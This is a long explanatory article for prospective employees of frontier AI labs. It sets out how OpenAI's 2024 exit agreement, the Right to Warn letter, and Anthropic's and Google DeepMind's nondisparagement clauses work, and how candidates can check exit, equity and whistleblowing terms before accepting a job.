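# Checking a frontier AI lab's whistleblowing, nondisparagement and exit terms before accepting a job

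## The terms that bind lab employees, and the advice to check them first

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Like other technology companies, they ask staff to sign contracts about secrecy, inventions and pay, and parts of those contracts stay in force after the job ends. These terms matter more than usual at a frontier lab because an employee may hold a large stake in the company and also come to believe that it is building something dangerous. Candidates are therefore advised to find out, before they accept, whether they could later object, report a danger, or leave and speak without losing money.

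The advice became more compelling in 2024, when reporters revealed that OpenAI had tied departing staff's equity to a lifelong promise not to criticise it. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

### What an employee signs, and when

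A candidate first receives an offer letter, which sets out the role, the salary and usually the equity. It comes with a confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which is a promise not to reveal confidential information. Mandelbaum and Smith (2024), who annotated a template job offer for California, tell candidates to also look for a clause that makes whatever the employee invents on the job the employer's property, and for a forced arbitration agreement, which sends later disputes with the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

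At this stage, some employers add a nondisparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company even when the criticism is true and reveals nothing confidential. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many Google DeepMind staff signed one as a condition of employment. Google says it has since changed its contracts for new hires (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026).

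An NDA and a nondisparagement agreement forbid different things, though people often confuse them. Suppose an engineer leaves a lab knowing that an unreleased model failed a safety test. An NDA forbids her to publish the result, even in a post that praises the lab. If she instead writes that the lab's public safety plan is too weak, the NDA does not apply, because she has revealed nothing confidential. A nondisparagement agreement forbids that post even if her criticism is correct.

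The equity documents, which come with the offer or soon after, set out how many shares or similar units the employee gets and when they vest. Equity vests once the employee has worked long enough to earn it. On a grant of 4,000 shares that vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two years keeps 2,000 and forfeits the rest. But the documents may let the company cancel or take back even vested equity, which is called a clawback. Holloway's *Questions Candidates Can Ask*, a general list for people weighing an equity offer, includes whether the company has any right to repurchase vested shares. The repurchase price matters because a forced sale at a token price is effectively a clawback, whereas one at market value is only a nuisance.

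Even secure shares may be hard to sell. While a company is private, often the only way to turn its equity into cash is a tender offer, an arranged sale of shares by their holders. If the company decides who may take part, it has leverage over former staff without cancelling their shares. How much this matters now depends on the lab. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, trade publicly. Anthropic's common stock had no public market before the offering described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but it began trading on 19 November 2026, as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports. Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. OpenAI has not yet listed, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its listing in 2027.

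The last document is the separation agreement, a contract offered to departing employees that usually includes a release of legal claims against the company. It may also contain a new NDA, a nondisparagement agreement or both, as OpenAI's did according to the reporter Kelsey Piper, whose description Willison (2024) reproduced. This agreement may restrict an employee's speech more than any other document she signs, but she will normally not see it until she is leaving. The equity documents she signed years earlier may already determine what happens to her shares if she refuses to sign it.

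Some things that affect speaking up don't require a signature. A whistleblowing policy is a company's written rules on how staff may report wrongdoing or danger, who handles reports and how reporters are protected from retaliation. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, and the category is narrower than many people expect. Ordinary whistleblower law, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, covers people who report violations of the law, while much of what worries lab staff is not illegal. Speak-up culture is how readily staff raise concerns in practice and how they are treated when they do. A lab can have a good policy and a poor culture, or the reverse.

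Joining first and learning the rules later does not seem to work well. Most insiders at frontier labs do not know whether their company has an internal whistleblowing policy, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about an organisation that supports and has surveyed such insiders.

### Who gives the advice

The fullest treatment is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose work with a large social impact. The review draws on three surveys of people the nonprofit regards as experts. 80,000 Hours revised it substantially in August 2024, a few months after the OpenAI revelations. Its recommendation is "it's complicated", because some safety roles may be among the most useful jobs anywhere, while most other roles mainly speed up a technology that 80,000 Hours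 considers very dangerous.

80,000 Hours warns that working at a lab may create a conflict of interest or limit what a person can do later. It cites OpenAI's exit terms, and although OpenAI dropped the practice, 80,000 Hours thinks a lab could still press former staff not to act against its interests. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who holds a financial stake in a lab. Another warning concerns "golden handcuffs", pay so high, and so weighted towards those who stay for the first few years, that people remain longer than they think they should. 80,000 Hours advises staff to "be ready to quit", which means keeping savings, friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and constantly asking themselves whether they could still leave.

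80,000 Hours sensibly tells readers to investigate a company for themselves and to trust actions that require sacrifice over statements, since a lab's staff are mostly honest but mostly already believe in the company. It does not tell readers to ask for the equity documents or the separation agreement. Doing so would fit its advice, because a contract term is harder for a company to go back on than a recruiter's assurance. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which may matter to readers comparing labs.

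A researcher who had just accepted a job on a lab's safety team lists much the same constraints in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*. Unsold equity and NDAs can follow a person out of the door, and vesting schedules can keep her from reaching it. The post adds something that no contract will show. Limits on public speech vary wildly between labs, and some of them are unspoken: an employee who admires a protest group such as PauseAI may find it hard to support the group openly, whatever her contract permits. (The writer took the job anyway.)

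There does not seem to be a checklist written for candidates at frontier labs. The closest thing is *How to Interview a Tech Company* (2024), a list of ten questions for students published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. Its newest reference dates from October 2019, so it doesn't account for anything that happened at OpenAI. Most of the questions are about discrimination, contractors, unions and government customers. The relevant question, the seventh, is whether the company has a process for employees to "safely object" to harmful uses of their work, and what protects people who report unethical projects. None of the ten covers equity, nondisparagement or exit terms, where the problems emerged in 2024.

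The guide assumes that candidates have power. Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year competing for students, so they listen to what students ask. But AI Now Institute warns in the introduction that asking may not be safe for everyone. A student who needs a job to get a visa or pay off debt risks more by annoying an interviewer than a graduate of an elite university does.

### Asking after the offer

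That warning affects when a candidate should ask. AI Now wrote its questions for the part of the interview when the interviewer invites them. In *Potential employees have a unique lever*, an anonymous lab employee instead recommends waiting for an offer and raising such questions before accepting it. Until then, the candidate is one of many, and a pointed question can only count against her. Once the lab has decided that it wants her, it cares far more about her opinion than about a stranger's forum post.

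The post suggests that, on the call after the offer, the candidate say she is excited about the role and name the one or two things that would make it an easy decision. If she declines, she writes to the recruiter and gives the reason. The post's sample email lists the lack of a whistleblower protection policy as one possible reason. The recruiter then has to explain to a manager why the lab lost someone it had chosen. One such explanation changes little, but if the same reason keeps coming up, people higher up learn that it is making recruiting harder. Candidates who accept can also help by saying publicly which of the lab's practices persuaded them.

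The evidence is thin, and the author calls it "anecdata". The author has seen people with offers win concessions and has heard recruiters describe how such requests shape strategy, but names no lab and no concession. The author also draws an analogy with existing staff, citing Google, which changed its sexual harassment rules and let a Pentagon contract lapse after employees protested.

Later events have weakened the Pentagon example. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google signed a contract in April 2026 letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", despite a petition from more than 600 employees. Worker pressure has won victories, such as the cancellation of Project Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, but Abdalla finds in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*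 that they have become rarer. Companies retaliate more, and they write contracts that worker pressure cannot cancel.

Still, those fights were over products and large customers. The post's own examples are ambitious too: a bigger alignment team, an independent board, slower scaling in coordination with other labs. A candidate who wants to read the separation agreement is asking for much less. Google's change to its new contracts, which came amid staff protests, suggests that employment terms may be easier to change than strategy. If the lab refuses, she still learns that it will not show her the document before she is bound. The argument for checking terms can therefore hold even if candidates have too little influence to reform the lab.

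The author acknowledges that a candidate's leverage depends on how much the lab wants to hire that person, and that the approach works best when many candidates ask for the same few things. It could also backfire, because labs that come to see safety-minded candidates as demanding may hire fewer of them. The author responds that the researchers who best understand where AI is heading also tend to be the ones who worry about it, so labs cannot easily hire for that understanding while avoiding people who worry. The author admits that this may not last.

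Most candidates will worry more about losing the offer for asking. The post's anonymous author calls this "extraordinarily unlikely" and has never heard of anything like it, but concedes that nobody can rule it out. That seems about right for a courteous question. The reassurance would be more convincing from a named author, but this one stayed anonymous so as not to "weird out" an employer.

The post also compares such requests to negotiating salary, which is common. However, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that pay negotiation is not part of Anthropic's hiring process. Candidates there can still ask to read a document, though the practice suggests that the company is used to giving everyone the same terms. Some candidates also recall being asked in Anthropic's culture interview how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.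 A candidate who has been asked this can fairly ask, once she has an offer, whether criticising the company would make her own shares worthless.

### Can a whistleblower act more than once?

Some people who urge engineers to refuse any job at a frontier lab would say that checking the terms misses the point. They agree that someone inside should be able to blow the whistle, but they doubt that a new hire will be that person, however good her contract.

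Their main reason is that a whistleblower usually gets one chance. Even if the law stops a lab from dismissing her, the lab can still move her away from sensitive research, and after that she has little new to report. So she will save her warning until the danger is beyond dispute, which may be too late. The danger may also never become that clear, since evidence that looks damning to a researcher may not persuade a policymaker. And a lab that fears leaks will keep its most important information among senior staff, so a recent hire may never see the thing worth reporting.

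A disputed case at OpenAI lends this some support. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that the company fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and one says the reason he heard was that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Turner, Scorah and Koch openly advocate for whistleblowers. Even 80,000 Hours, which is much friendlier to lab jobs, says that internal complaints, whistleblowing or resignation will in many cases change nothing and could backfire. It advises against taking a role mainly in the hope of influencing the company.

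The objection applies more strongly to whistleblowing policies than to exit terms. A policy can protect an employee's job without protecting her access to information, but someone who has already left has no access to lose. If she hasn't signed a nondisparagement agreement, she can keep criticising the lab's public conduct. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's nondisparagement agreement and later signed the Right to Warn letter.

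Terms are therefore a better reason to turn down an offer than to accept one. A clause that puts vested equity at risk for honest criticism can be reason enough to decline an otherwise attractive job, but the absence of such a clause is not a reason to join. An engineer who would join only so that she could speak up in an emergency will probably see little secret information in her first years, and the lab will perhaps listen to her objections once.

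## OpenAI's exit agreement and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a safety research team at OpenAI, resigned. Leike's first public statement was "I resigned." On 17 May the reporter Kelsey Piper offered a reason why people who left OpenAI said so little in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). She had seen the exit agreement, which made their equity, often worth millions of dollars, conditional on lifelong silence about the company's faults.

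### How the papers worked together

OpenAI paid much of its staff's compensation in units, which entitle the holder to a share of profits and which staff treated much like stock. Vox obtained the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled these units. Under one clause, a former employee would lose her vested units unless she signed a general release within 60 days of leaving.

This was harsher than the release of legal claims that employers often ask departing staff for in return for severance pay, which the employee would not otherwise get. OpenAI asked for the release in return for units she had already earned.

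The second part was the release, which staff received as they left. It contained the lifelong nondisparagement agreement and a confidentiality clause that forbade them even to admit that the agreement existed. The description that Willison reproduced also lists an arbitration clause, a nonsolicitation clause and a broad promise of "noninterference". Piper reported that someone who signed could still lose all her vested units if she later broke the agreement, so the threat lasted as long as she held them.

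The third part was OpenAI's control over sales. The incorporation documents gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. If OpenAI excluded a former employee with units worth $1 million on paper from every sale, she would still own them but could not turn them into cash. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

OpenAI did make this threat at least once. According to Vox, a former employee declined the first agreement and found a lawyer. The company then sent him new papers, replacing the warning that he might lose his units with a warning that he would be ineligible for future tender events unless he signed. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that OpenAI did not expect that to change. It is still unclear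 who authorised the threat.

The documents also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", though this power got less attention. It matters to anyone who plans to object from inside the company, since she may be dismissed rather than resign.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the equity documents allowed 60. One employee asked for an extra week and the other for two. OpenAI's representatives resisted, and told the employee who wanted two weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". Most departing employees gave in. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer Vox consulted, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

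### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake.

If he signed, he would keep the units and could hope to sell them at the next tender offer. But he could never publicly give reasons for leaving that reflected badly on OpenAI, and he could not tell anyone what he had agreed to. If he refused, the documents allowed OpenAI to cancel the units after 60 days. Even if it did not, he would need its permission to sell them. He refused, and assumed he had lost the money.

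It is less clear what Kokotajlo lost. Piper reported that he had to surrender what would probably have become a huge sum. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. Futurism pointed out that this seems to contradict Kokotajlo. Both accounts may be accurate. As far as Kokotajlo could know at the time, he was giving up the money, and OpenAI changed course before, by its own account, it had cancelled anything. Asked whether its statement was a change of policy, the company said only that it "reflects reality". Piper's sources close to the company understood it as a change.

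Because he refused to sign, he could also talk about the agreement. Former colleagues who had signed could not confirm that it existed, which must have made it harder for the next person to find out about it.

### What the executives had signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

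Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Kwon and the company's head of personnel had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, in three places.

Altman's signature does not prove that he read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers give them. Kwon's position is weaker because the condition was in a short letter to departing staff. For a candidate, though, who knew is secondary. The term survived for about five years at a company whose leaders say they disapproved of it, and people obeyed it even though OpenAI never carried out the threat. A recruiter who says that a lab has never used a clause may be telling the truth, but the clause may still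 deter people from speaking out.

### The release of 23 May, and its exception

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI released most of the recipients from the nondisparagement agreement and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers.

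The exception was for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Such terms usually come from a negotiated departure, so probably few people were still bound, but they may have included some of the most senior. OpenAI's later statements are not quite consistent on this point. Kwon repeated the exception in a letter to senators at the end of July (NDTV, 2024). A day later, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees", according to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald (2024). A person with a mutual agreement would have been wise to rely on her own letter rather than the press statement.

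OpenAI's May promises covered cancellation of units and criticism of the company. Vox noted at the time that OpenAI had not yet committed to letting people sell their units whether or not they had signed the exit agreement or criticised the company. The third part of the mechanism, OpenAI's control over who could sell, was therefore still in place.

### Would a court have enforced it?

OpenAI's exit agreement may not have been enforceable. Courts in the United States generally enforce a promise only if the person who makes it gets something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The agreement that Vox saw let the employee keep her vested equity in return for a lifetime of silence. If that equity was already hers, OpenAI gave her nothing for her promise.

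A related argument is that the exit terms went beyond what the employee expected when she joined. She had agreed to sign a general release, which most people would take to mean a waiver of claims. A company cannot normally use such a phrase years later to add a speech ban, a secrecy clause and any other terms it wants.

OpenAI could have answered that the units were never fully hers. The condition was in the equity documents from the start, so signing gave her a real benefit by letting her keep the units. This seems a fair defence of the waiver of claims but a poor one of the nondisparagement agreement, which nobody had told her about. State law might change the analysis, and no court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's agreement.

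Former employees had good reason not to rush to court over the agreement, so it could keep them quiet for years even if it was void. A former employee with $2 million in units who was 80% sure the agreement was void would face an expected loss of $400,000 by challenging it, plus legal fees, and would win only permission to criticise her old employer. Because OpenAI controls the units, she would have to bring the case. The secrecy clause would make it dangerous to compare notes with others in her position, and the seven-day deadline would leave her little time to get advice. Even if she won, OpenAI could still leave her out of the next tender offer.

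### Free to criticise, but not to reveal

After the May notice, members of an online forum kept a public tally of former staff who said they were free to speak. The tally was short at first, and some members doubted that OpenAI had released many people. The journalist who had broken the story replied that she was quite confident it had, and that the overwhelming majority of those who got the email had not immediately commented in public. Such a tally can show that particular people are free to speak, but a person's absence from it is poor evidence that they aren't.

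One former employee added that confidentiality duties had restrained criticism more than the nondisparagement agreement had. This is plausible, because most of what only insiders know is confidential, and the May notice did not lift the duty of confidentiality. Someone released from nondisparagement can call OpenAI reckless but may be unable to share the evidence.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues) that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were still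 at OpenAI, so Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an example. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety testing into a week to meet a launch date, which seemed to conflict with a safety pledge it had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Even if the employees were right, the pledge was voluntary, so anyone who reported a breach might have had no legal protection.

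The letter therefore asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise these concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
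3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take their concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The word "hindering" in the first principle is well chosen because it covers exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation. A promise like OpenAI's of 23 May would therefore not satisfy the principle. But the principle protects only criticism about risk, so it would not protect an employee who objected to how her lab treats contractors.

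The fourth principle is the most demanding because it lets staff decide when a company's procedures have failed. Companies dislike this, and a wrong decision could make dangerous technical details public. To limit this risk, the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public, which gives a company that wants to avoid leaks a reason to create the process soon.

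OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but it did not adopt the four principles. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo telling the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. As the headline suggests, readers who hoped for a specific revelation were disappointed, but people who say that confidentiality agreements silence them can hardly disclose what those agreements cover to prove it.

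### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more other insiders, acting as anonymous whistleblowers, wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the contracts. The SEC enforces the laws that protect investors. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter followed a formal complaint.

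The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. A contract can break this rule even if the company never enforces the contract. According to Whistleblower Network News, OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses did not exempt reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to waive the rewards the law offers for successful reports.

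OpenAI answered that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency. The whistleblowers' lawyers had anticipated this defence, pointing out that the SEC had sanctioned the engineering company KBR in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of OpenAI's updated agreements, the number of times employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. His staff had requested records twice in July, but OpenAI had not supplied them by 1 August.

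The SEC does not appear to have taken public action against OpenAI over these agreements. It may have looked into the matter and closed it, or it may never have opened a case. The agency still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

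Even a victory would have given lab staff limited help, because the rule protects reports to the SEC about securities law, such as a report that a lab misled its investors about safety testing. It does not protect a newspaper interview or a blog post that calls the lab's safety plan inadequate. The policy OpenAI (2026) has since published similarly allows reports to government agencies but otherwise keeps the ban on revealing trade secrets.

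### What a candidate could have found

A careful candidate in 2023 could have found part of the problem in the hiring papers. The employment contract mentioned that she would have to sign a general release when she left or lose even her vested units, which was reason enough to ask for the text of the release. If she had also obtained the holding company's documents, she would have seen the 60-day limit, the discretion over tender offers and the power to eliminate a dismissed employee's units. Former employees gave Vox copies of these documents, but it is not clear that recruits routinely received them.

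She could not have found the nondisparagement agreement, the secrecy clause or the seven-day deadline, which appeared only when employees left. Asking around would not have helped much either, because the people who knew the terms best had promised not to mention them. A former employee who seems unwilling to discuss her departure may have signed something similar, or may be discreet.

### Tender offers and stock-market listings

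OpenAI's staff still depend on company-run share sales. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that the company completed a tender offer of about $7 billion in August 2026. It is encouraging that both current and former employees could take part. But this time OpenAI organised the sale and was also the only buyer, instead of bringing in outside investors.

A public listing would end most of this dependence, because shareholders can sell on an exchange without asking their old employer. But OpenAI's listing is not yet certain, even for 2027. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said only that it expected to be ready by 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Someone who joins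 now may therefore need a tender offer at least once to sell shares.

Since Anthropic's listing, a lock-up schedule rather than a tender offer determines when most insiders can sell their shares. A lock-up is a temporary ban on selling after a company goes public. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the prospectus's schedule. Directors, staff and former staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares in total on the first day. More shares can be sold on set dates from 15 December, and the rest follow over about a year. Waiting can be expensive, since the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. But a published timetable is much harder to use against one critic than a private decision about whom to invite to a sale.

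If the equity documents contain a clawback clause that lets a company cancel vested units when someone refuses to sign a release, the company can still use it after listing on a stock exchange. But an employee who has sold her shares, or moved them into her own brokerage account, has much less left for the company to cancel.

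## Nondisparagement clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Like OpenAI, Anthropic put nondisparagement terms in some of its agreements with departing staff. Google DeepMind put them in the contracts that many of its London staff signed to start work. Neither lab seems to have tied the terms to vested equity, the link that made OpenAI's version so coercive.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

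In the summer of 2024, soon after OpenAI released most of its former staff from nondisparagement agreements, a member of an online forum accused Anthropic of using a similar agreement. Citing private information, the member wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company and never to reveal the promise. The member knew of no threat to vested equity but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

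Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that Anthropic had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing shares by criticising it. But it had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements (separation agreements that offer extra pay, usually to people the company is dismissing or laying off) and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed a nondisparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against someone who raised safety concerns.

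He also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. The forum member objected that the agreements were clear and forbade it. A researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 then confirmed having signed one that explicitly barred any discussion of its existence or terms. Anthropic clarified that it did not deny having offered confidential nondisparagement agreements, and that everyone who had signed one could now say so, whatever the document said.

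In its clarification, Anthropic said it would continue to honour its own nondisparagement and nondisclosure obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. This commits the company to keep its promises to former staff, but leaves open whether they are still bound by their own. Someone with a mutual agreement would have to ask.

One participant, who had founded a startup, defended Anthropic by saying that such clauses are ordinary. The founder had received two severance templates, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and both contained a nondisparagement clause and a clause keeping the agreement confidential. Companies use confidentiality clauses mainly to stop staff from comparing payouts. The founder also pointed out that someone who refuses to sign a normal severance agreement gives up only a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned.

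The financial difference matters because OpenAI had threatened equity that its staff had already earned. The secrecy is harder to excuse, since a company can keep the size of a payout confidential without hiding that it paid someone not to disparage it. Candidates who ask former staff about a lab need to know whether those people are free to answer.

It is still unclear how many people signed. One former employee who left in mid-2023 had received no such offer, and forum members pointed out that severance usually goes only to people who lose their jobs. Anthropic also did not say in the exchange whether it would still enforce old agreements against criticism unrelated to safety, so a former employee who wanted to criticize its treatment of contractors, for example, could not safely rely on McCandlish's statement.

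Anthropic later put part of this in writing in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. It promised not to impose nondisparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and said any nondisparagement clause it offered would let people disclose that the clause exists. This promise too is limited to safety, and Anthropic has since revised the policy, so a candidate should check that the current version still includes it.

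Anthropic staff have continued to leave and criticise the company. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* mentions recent resignations over Anthropic's handling of AI and does not mention any contractual limits on what those people could say. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who criticises a former employer may have signed no agreement, been released from one, or decided to break one and accept the risk. An engineer at Google DeepMind did the last of these in October 2026.

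### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, who joined Google DeepMind in May 2023, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts. "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life," she told the BBC in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

She spoke anyway, because she thought the public should know and because, in her view, "talking about facts is not criticizing". The second reason is risky to rely on, because a nondisparagement agreement can cover true statements. In the same interview she also said that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there, which most people would call criticism. She seems to have understood the danger. Breese reports that Liguori had always accepted that Google might fire her for her activism, but found the prospect of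 a lawsuit "different".

Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, had resigned earlier that month over similar concerns. The two departures led UK colleagues to check their own contracts for the clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The Washington Post reported on the dispute on 3 November, after reviewing one employment contract and interviewing two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The clause forbids staff to criticise Google publicly for the rest of their lives. Nobody outside Google seems to know how many people signed it.

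Staff organised a discussion group about the clause, and dozens took part. Wilkins reports that some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that the public deserves to know about the technology and often learns of its harms only when staff speak out. The employees want Google to remove the clause from the contracts they have already signed.

Google has not agreed to that. An executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the restriction against people who have left, and a spokesperson confirmed that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires. According to Radar Digital, Google removed the part that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, so new hires still seem to be under a ban while they work there. Some coverage makes this change sound larger, such as The A.V. Club's description of Google removing "the NDA" from new contracts.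 Neither change affects new hires' separate duty of confidentiality.

| Employee | What the contract forbids | What Google has said |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract, still at Google | Public criticism, now and for life | No promise about current staff |
| Old contract, has left | Public criticism for life | It does not enforce the clause |
| New contract, still at Google | Apparently, public criticism while employed | No promise about current staff |
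| New contract, has left | No lasting ban on criticism | It removed the lasting ban |

Google also told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, and pointed to internal channels for raising concerns. Those channels may be useful, but they don't address the complaint, which is about speaking publicly. As of early November, the old contracts were unchanged.

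A lifetime ban on criticism also covers whatever the company does later. Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that DeepMind had been a "dream company" when she applied. In 2025, two years after she joined, Google dropped commitments in its AI principles that had ruled out weapons and surveillance work. Her promise not to criticise Google covered the new policy too. A candidate cannot know what a lab will be doing in ten years, so such a clause may matter to her later even if she sees nothing to criticise today.

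### What UK law already overrides

The disputed contracts belong to staff in Britain, where the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. If an engineer's report qualifies, the clause does not apply to it, however Google words the clause and whether or not it has promised anything.

Much public criticism would not qualify, however. The worker must disclose information, not just an opinion. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or a cover-up of one of these. Disclosures to her employer are the most easily protected. Disclosures to a newspaper usually have to meet further conditions. For instance, she may need to have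 raised the matter with her employer already, or to have good reason to expect retaliation if she did. Radar Digital notes that the protection continues after she leaves the job.

Suppose an engineer knows that a model gave usable instructions for making a dangerous virus, and that her managers plan to release the model anyway. Her information tends to show a danger to health, so she would have a fairly good case, especially if she had first reported it internally. Liguori's objection to Google's military contracts is harder to bring under the Act, because the Pentagon deal was already public and calling it shameful is a moral judgement. A researcher who fears that a future system will escape human control has a less certain case than the engineer, because the Act covers likely dangers and a tribunal may decide that hers is only possible. She would need a lawyer's opinion before relying on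 the Act.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 voids terms that stop workers from alleging harassment or discrimination, but it does little for someone with a safety concern. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, has called on the government to extend its November 2026 proposal on NDAs to AI insiders. If ministers agreed, a lab employee's warning might no longer have to fit the categories of protected disclosure listed in the Employment Rights Act 1996.

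After Wynn-Williams published a critical memoir in 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stopped her from promoting it. Meta relied on a nondisparagement clause in the severance agreement she had signed years earlier.

### Does a clause nobody enforces still silence people?

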